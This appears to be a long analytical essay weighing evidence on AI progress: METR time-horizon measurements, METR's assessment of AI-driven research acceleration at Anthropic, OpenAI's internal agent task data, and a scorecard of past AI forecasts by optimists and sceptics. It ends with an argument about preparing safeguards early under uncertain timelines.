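METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it takes from the same curve, and they are far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. These two points fix the whole curve. Each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by a third:

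| Time a person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 12 minutes | 69% |
| 2 hours 25 minutes | 60% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 19 hours 16 minutes | 31% |

The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If doubling a task's length cut the odds of success to a quarter, the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon instead of less than a tenth of it. The slow fall suggests that length is only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. A model does some long tasks easily because they resemble its training, and fails at some short ones. The curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds for 99% reliability, but it is unreliable that far from the data.

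The measurements are also imprecise. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. On the new collection, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12. The switch to the new collection raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

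The new tasks also changed the recent trend. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new ones, though over the full period from 2019 they had doubled about every 196 days on either set. By the spring, the tasks were too easy to measure the best models with any precision. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

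### The update of 20 November 2026

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old collection, along with more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

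Faisal gives no success rate for either figure. METR has used 50% for its headline horizons, so these figures probably do too. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means horizons grow tenfold in a year. That doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days in METR's January figures, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed.

The update makes it hard to argue that the trend had already ended, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful a system with a one-week horizon would be in a real workplace, where conditions are messier.

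### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In the same month, METR published its findings on whether AI speeds up AI research. Four of its researchers had been at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying internal test scores and training records and interviewing about fifteen employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score.

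Zvi quotes the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

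Some of this evidence came from models Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which left out the newest of these models, was 1.7. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in pace.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If we apply that share to the extra pace, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times. METR stressed that the 80% is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

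METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought none of these could explain why it had lasted.

Outsiders can't check most of the argument for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could have helped other developers move faster. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that critics also question METR's independence,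 because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

Some of the public evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, citing its small sample and earlier research on how badly people estimate such effects.

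The amount of code is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argued that this implies researchers were getting more than twice as much done. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every result needs a fixed amount of code and thinking, then even instant coding could at most double the number of results, and the amount of code with it. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have found ways to use code, which is now faster to write, in place of other work.

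Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One reader replied that people tried more product ideas once code became easier to produce, but found good ones about as often as before.

### Spending as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that a faster rise in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the faster progress, Ramez Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Their analysis doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI.

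This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in the computing used for training. A company can also spend more on experiments, staff and data. The two explanations may overlap, since a company that pays to run thousands of AI agents is both spending more and using more AI. The difference still matters because Anthropic can't keep multiplying its budget indefinitely, whereas AI that improves its own successors might sustain the acceleration after spending levels off.

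Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can move faster than the leaders because it already knows what is possible. OpenAI's progress partly supports this explanation. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index. Epoch's own figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, far from double, although the two figures cover different periods and may cover different models.

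Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, which is a different cause from AI doing research. METR warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more exceptional than it was.

### A doubled pace and the distance left

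Even if METR is right about the cause, a faster pace doesn't show how much more progress human-level AI needs. If it needs 30 years of progress at the old pace, it would take about 16 years at a steady 1.9 times that pace. If it needs only four years of progress at the old pace, it would take about two.

If the pace itself kept doubling every year, Anthropic would make 2 years of old-pace progress in the first year, then 4, 8 and 16 in the next three, for a total of 30 years' progress in four. The optimists' argument from AI research therefore depends on the acceleration continuing, and METR has observed only about one doubling.

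Work that AI can't do may keep fast progress from continuing. Suppose AI does 80% of the work in a research project, ten times as fast as people did. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, of which 20 are for the work that people still do. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. To shorten it further, AI would have to take over more of the work that people still do.

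METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress within twelve months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit. In September OpenAI named two possible constraints, the supply of computing power and research work that is hard to automate, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's researchers rarely assigned high-level planning to its agents.

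### Judgement without quick feedback

Planning a research programme is hard to automate partly because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody can score a plan straight away. A research direction may take a year to succeed or fail, and experts may still disagree about why.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noted that reasoning models had improved most where answers are easy to verify. They also warned that developers sometimes tune models for tests in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real uses.

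METR has begun to test both kinds of ability. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, one task was a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which can be scored by measuring training time. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated for quality.

The November update included more tasks of the second kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers need to do much more work to understand the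 problem.

Designing a test for AI is an ordinary part of METR's work, so the failure counts against any claim that AI can already replace METR's researchers. It is weaker evidence about how far away human-level AI is, because a design that is almost useful and one that makes no sense both count as failures. Models could therefore improve a good deal and still score zero. We would need scores from several generations of models on the same tasks to learn whether judgement is improving more slowly than programming.

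### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI has published figures over time for the tasks that its own researchers give to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often the agents succeeded without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, on work that somebody wanted done. But success varied greatly with the kind of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

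That last figure complicates the idea that AI does well wherever someone can check the result. Agents did far worse at such code than at answering technical questions, where they succeeded 72% of the time, even though engineers can test the code, at least in part. One possible reason is that the code has to fit into a large existing system with unwritten requirements.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegated. If they learned which tasks the agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the model hadn't changed. If they instead delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the progress. Separating these effects would require testing the agents on a fixed set of tasks.

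Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In May the median researcher's agents did 0.5 eight-hour days of work per day. In October they did 5.7, at a list price of about $2,400. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that more activity doesn't by itself show that science is moving faster.

People still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), researchers credited people with every central idea they named for the pre-training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep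 their advantage for long.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam uses the OpenAI data, and similar data from Google, to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that METR's chart would imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for the same OpenAI models and six hours for the Google ones, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

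Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than the one OpenAI's data give because he adjusted for failures that were not the model's fault, such as when a researcher set an ambiguous or impossible task or a tool broke. He says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his main conclusions.

The figures on the other side of the comparison are extrapolations. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the Epoch index, and Naam assumes the same holds for newer models. If it doesn't, the gap could be larger or smaller than 33-fold.

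Part of the gap may also come from how people time the tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes an outsider five hours might take the engineer who wrote the code half an hour. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how fast its own experts work, this difference could explain a factor of ten, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. The gap would still matter to OpenAI, which has to compare an agent with the expert it already employs.

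Comparisons like these are only fair when both sides use the same success rate:

| Figure | Success rate | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| A working week, doubling every 3.6 months (METR, reported by Faisal) | Not given, probably 50% | Test tasks |
| 2 to 4 hours (OpenAI) | 46% | Real tasks |
| 16 minutes at OpenAI, adjusted (Naam) | 80% | Real tasks |
| 9 minutes at Google (Naam) | 80% | Real tasks |
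| Gaps of 33 and 41 times (Naam) | 80% on both sides | Extrapolated test horizons against real tasks |

METR's working week of 40 hours is 150 times as long as Naam's 16 minutes, but much of that gap comes from comparing a 50% horizon with an 80% one.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate at 50%. We can treat its two groups of tasks as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a curve of METR's kind through the success rates:

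| Rough horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

If METR's working week is a 50% horizon, meaning the length of task that agents complete half the time, the gap at that success rate is about 18-fold. The real 50% horizon also doubled about every five months, while the real 80% horizon hardly changed. By this estimate, OpenAI's agents became much better at tasks they used to fail, but not much more reliable on short ones.

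### Whether the gap is a delay

Exponential growth would make up a 33-fold gap quickly. Five doublings make a factor of 32, and at 3.6 months each they take 18 months. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, AI's performance in real work would always be about 18 months behind what the tests imply, and an optimist would only need to make each predicted date that much later.

This reasoning fails if the gap is growing, and Naam finds that it is. He reports that from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart. The rough estimates above also suggest that the gap is growing. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows almost fourfold between March and October. Over the same period, OpenAI's 50% horizon on real tasks grew 2.6-fold, so the gap widened by about half. Its 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold, so the gap tripled.

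How long the real horizon takes to reach the level that METR's tests show today depends on how fast it doubles. At a 50% success rate, the real horizon of OpenAI's agents would have to grow 18-fold, which would take about 21 months. At 80%, it would have to grow 33-fold, which would take about eight years with a doubling every 19 months. By then, the test horizons would have moved far ahead.

The eight-year figure is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had completed 14% of the longer tasks in March instead of 13%, the same calculation would give a little over three years. Seven months of data on a changing mix of tasks aren't enough to tell which is right. But they show that we can't turn a doubling time measured on tests into a date for real work without first measuring how the gap changes over time.

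### What would show that the gains carry over

OpenAI could measure the gap much better with data it already has. It could set aside several hundred real tasks from one month, including ones that researchers wouldn't have trusted to an agent, and give the same tasks to each new model. Experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or a model had done the work. If the gains on tests carry over, the 50% and 80% horizons on these tasks should double about as fast as METR's, even if they start much lower. If they double more slowly, the gains carry over only in part.

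METR's judgement tasks could serve the same purpose. Its staff could ask each new generation of models to design tests for AI, mix these designs with ones by people, and rate them all without knowing which is which. A rise from no useful designs to a few, and then to about as many as people produce, would be strong evidence for the optimists' view. METR would have to keep the ratings private, because a developer who trained a model on them would make this another task with quick feedback.

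Choosing what to research is the hardest ability to test because the results take so long to arrive. AI companies could shorten the wait by testing models on past decisions, using their records of unpublished experiments, including many that failed. A company could show a model twenty proposals from two years ago, with only what the researchers knew at the time, and ask which five deserved the computing power. If the model regularly chose better than the research managers had, without having seen the outcomes in training, it would be showing skill at work that people at OpenAI still mostly do themselves.

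## How the forecasts of sceptics and optimists have fared

Some of the forecasts that optimists and sceptics have made about AI's progress are now old enough to check. A fair comparison uses only forecasts with a date and a checkable outcome, which rules out many of the best-known remarks on either side.

### Promises from 1965 to 2016

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, wrote that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. Two years later Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. A generation is rarely longer than thirty years, which puts his date at 1997 at the latest. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion that year, but it could only play chess. Both men were wrong by decades, and their failures are more relevant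 than most because their forecasts were about human-level AI itself.

Engineers working on speech recognition were wrong more often. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they repeated this every year for decades. From 1997 on, Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would become mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Good spoken dialogue took nearly thirty years and, according to Pieraccini, a completely different technology. The early optimists deserve little credit for its arrival, because anyone who predicts something "within three years" every year for thirty years will be right about three times, even without knowing much about the subject.

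In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have passed, and American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Software does match radiologists at detecting some conditions. But Hinton had based advice about a whole occupation on a forecast about one of its skills, and radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

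### *AI 2027* and its grades

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop up to 2026, and Williams thinks the forecast has held up surprisingly well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of its misses. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't come.

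The authors of *AI 2027* grade it by comparing the real pace of progress with the pace they predicted. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the real pace at about 65% of the predicted one. At that rate, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would stretch to 32, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Some of the predictions for 2025 were:

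| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench prediction was worse than it looks, because the score started at 72%. The predicted gain was 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the respondents' arguments reasonable and the shortfall slightly puzzling.

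In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the real pace to between 70% and 90%. But it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one about SWE-bench, from the calculation, so some of the increase may come from the change in method. It called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss" because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described.

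These grades cover only what *AI 2027* predicted would happen before its most famous claim, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within months. That claim isn't due until next year, and it could be wrong even if the predictions about revenue and computing power are right. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which also predicted AGI by 2027, is in a similar position. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of its main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), and four still open or too early to grade.

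### Marcus's wall and his bets

In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay arguing that scaling alone wouldn't make networks reliable. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 within about a year, and optimists have quoted the title ever since. Read as a forecast that progress was about to stop, the title was badly wrong. But Marcus gave no date and no score that systems would fail to reach, and people still dispute his claim about scaling and reliability.

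He was more specific in March 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring several more models at GPT-4's level, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no reliable fix for made-up answers. These predictions all came true. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is harder to defend, because OpenAI's reasoning models made their breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 that December.

His bets are easier to judge. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and Musk did not take it up. Marcus proposed five tasks and would have conceded if AI could do three:

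- follow a film and explain the characters' motives;
- do the same for a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write 10,000 lines of faultless code from a layperson's description;
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the last of these is at least close. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen looks much further off.

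In December 2024 Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a harder version. He wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and the ten include writing Pulitzer-worthy books and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to charity, whereas Marcus would give only $2,000. At those stakes, the bet is worthwhile for Marcus if he thinks he has more than a 9% chance of winning, and for Brundage only if he puts his own chance above 91%. A win for Marcus would show that Brundage was overconfident, but not that Marcus had been confident of winning.

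### Brooks's scorecard

Among sceptics, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the most thorough record of his forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions with dates attached, covering cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic" overall.

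Rodney Brooks's best-known success in AI is his prediction that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. He counts large language models as fulfilling it, though he says he had no idea they would be the next big thing. The dates fit, since the models became famous in 2023 and are based on a 2017 paper. But language models are deep learning, so they don't meet his description of something beyond it.

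Brooks's forecasts about robots have been more accurate. He predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could help elderly people in and out of bed, wash them and help them use the toilet, or one that could carry a parcel from a van through the front door. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared both predictions correct 18 months early because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either robot. He was too optimistic about conversational AI. He expected products by 2025 that could remember long-term context, but he thinks language models still need a better form of memory to do this.

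Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they can be wrong only if the technology arrives before then. He also sometimes decides that an apparent arrival doesn't count. For example, he predicted that driverless taxis would pick people up anywhere in a service area no earlier than 2032, and he says Waymo hasn't delivered what the industry promised because people help its cars remotely. That distinction is real, but he made it after the cars were on the road.

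It is too early to judge Rodney Brooks's predictions about the abilities closest to human-level AI. He expects no AI with an ongoing existence like a mouse's before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048, and none before 2050 that understands people as a six-year-old does.

### The superforecasters' 2.3%

Brooks and Marcus chose which predictions to make. In a tournament everyone answers the same questions, and the organisers publish the bad answers along with the good ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts and some superforecasters, who had proved unusually accurate in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the chances they gave to the results that AI went on to achieve:

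| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A single result given a 2.3% chance might be bad luck. If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all of them would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. But better language models raised all four, so we should treat them as closer to one large surprise than to four. The experts also did better than the superforecasters on each one.

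The participants were too cautious about AI test scores, which can jump when a company releases a new model, but too optimistic about industries that have to build plants. The superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 32 times as much as the plants actually did.

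The institute's later panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists has also underestimated how quickly AI would progress on tests and mathematics. In November 2025, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year, but the Riemann hypothesis was resolved within about a year of the report.

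In another round, which opened on 20 April 2026, the panel forecast what METR's longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the round closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

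### Cotra's correction

Following the trend closely doesn't prevent such errors. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Biological Anchors* and now works at METR, predicted how long the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, and at that rate the best would reach somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40.

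In February METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, the increase was already more than half of what Cotra had expected for the whole year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the estimate literally because it was so imprecise. She gave more weight to the fact that the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

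METR's November update put the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, it is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. The comparison is rough, because a newer model may raise the figure before the year ends and METR has changed its tasks since her forecasts. But she seems to have been too low by a factor of nearly two in January and, so far, too high by a factor of more than two in March, even though she is one of the people best placed to follow the trend.

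Cotra also wondered whether the measure would remain meaningful. People can usually divide a month of programming into smaller jobs, but not an hour spent finding one bug. An AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by assigning the parts to copies of itself. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because a project goes better when everyone on it understands the whole project.

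### The spread of dates in 2026

Current forecasts of human-level AI and related milestones run from next year to the next century.

| Forecasters and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could do every occupation | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agree that a strict form of AGI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
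| Its superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" AI passes harder tests, one of them physical | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace a company's AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The researchers' survey answers are the oldest of these forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. They also report that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

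The institute's panel used a demanding definition, under which the AI must be on sale, outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date of 2050 is conditional on that agreement, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

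On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the weak version of general AI requires one system to hold a convincing conversation, resolve Winograd schemas, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. The stronger version also requires it to assemble a model car. Neither version requires the system to run a payroll department or manage a clinic.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved most. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company would keep such a system even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. In August his colleague Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a more advanced "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably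 arrive in 2027. Such a system would be worth more to a company than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They calculated that, if the estimate is correct, the acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their revision therefore relies heavily on one uncertain estimate that outsiders can't fully check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%.

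Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, in January 2025 the leaders of AI companies gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, without clearly defining AGI. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* rated about 6% likely.

### What a good record is worth

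People remember spectacular failures, such as Simon's twenty-year forecast for human-level machines and Hinton's forecast about radiologists, but nobody knows how many duller forecasts from the same years came true. Forecasting tournaments and panels are better evidence because they record every answer. Their results on AI test scores mostly show that cautious forecasters underestimated progress. The exceptions are recent, such as SWE-bench, where forecasters who extrapolated from rapid gains overestimated the scores.

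Optimists' forecasts about occupations have fared worse, and sceptics' forecasts about robots have fared well, but real-world results haven't always lagged behind test results. AI companies' revenue in 2025 slightly exceeded what *AI 2027* predicted and was about twice what respondents to the survey about that year expected. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but they may pay for a tool that helps an accountant long before any tool can replace one.

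Accurate forecasts of test scores would also be better evidence of how far away human-level AI is if we knew which score it requires. The AI Futures Project says it doesn't know what time horizon its Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Two people could predict METR's results perfectly for five years and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks a one-month horizon is enough and the other thinks METR's tests don't measure the missing ability. The 2022 tournament is a partial check on this, since participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

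Optimists' forecasts of next year's benchmark scores deserve some trust, at least when they follow the trend, and so do forecasts by sceptics such as Brooks of how slowly robots will reach people's homes. Neither side has earned that trust on how far away human-level AI is. The optimists' oldest forecasts of human-level AI failed, and the dates in their recent ones haven't arrived yet. Sceptics have been right every year that human-level AI wouldn't arrive that year, but they would have been right so far even if it were going to arrive in 2028.

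The tournament's next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Four more years without AGI would therefore tell us very little about which group better judged how far away it is.

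## What caution requires when the distance is unknown

If neither side's dates for human-level AI deserve much trust, caution means both claiming no more than the evidence shows and preparing for an outcome that nobody can rule out. A volcanologist who can't tell when a volcano will erupt shouldn't announce a date, but the town below may still need a second road out, depending on what the road costs, how long it takes to build and what an eruption would do.

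Someone can accept the need for caution in predicting when human-level AI will arrive and still dispute the need for caution in preparing for it. Two people may agree that it could arrive in three years or in fifty, while one wants new laws now and the other thinks that laws written with so little knowledge would do more harm than good. Conversely, an executive who promises AGI by next year and spends heavily on safety is cautious in preparing but not in predicting.

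### Lead time and the median date

The case for preparing early depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose safeguards for human-level AI take eight years to build. They might include reliable tests of whether a system follows its instructions, inspectors who can run the tests, and laws that give the inspectors access. Suppose also that a forecaster gives human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving within six years, 20% within eight, 30% within 13 and 50% within 25. These figures are invented, though the median, about 2051, is close to the median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

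This forecaster can truthfully say that human-level AI is probably more than two decades away, but that does not justify delaying work on safeguards until year 17, eight years before the median date.

| Work on safeguards starts | Safeguards are ready | Chance that human-level AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 8 | 20% |
| In 5 years | Year 13 | 30% |
| In 17 years | Year 25 | 50% |

Even an immediate start leaves a 20% chance of being too late, and the median alone isn't enough to calculate that figure. A second forecaster might agree with the first about the next 13 years but put the median at 60 years. Both would have the same reason to start now, because a five-year delay adds ten percentage points to the chance of being caught unprepared under either forecast.

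Whether those ten points are worth paying for depends on how much harm the safeguards would prevent. If starting five years earlier costs an extra 2 billion euros, it pays off on average when the safeguards would prevent more than 20 billion euros of harm. If work done that early has only an even chance of suiting the AI that eventually arrives, the threshold doubles to 40 billion.

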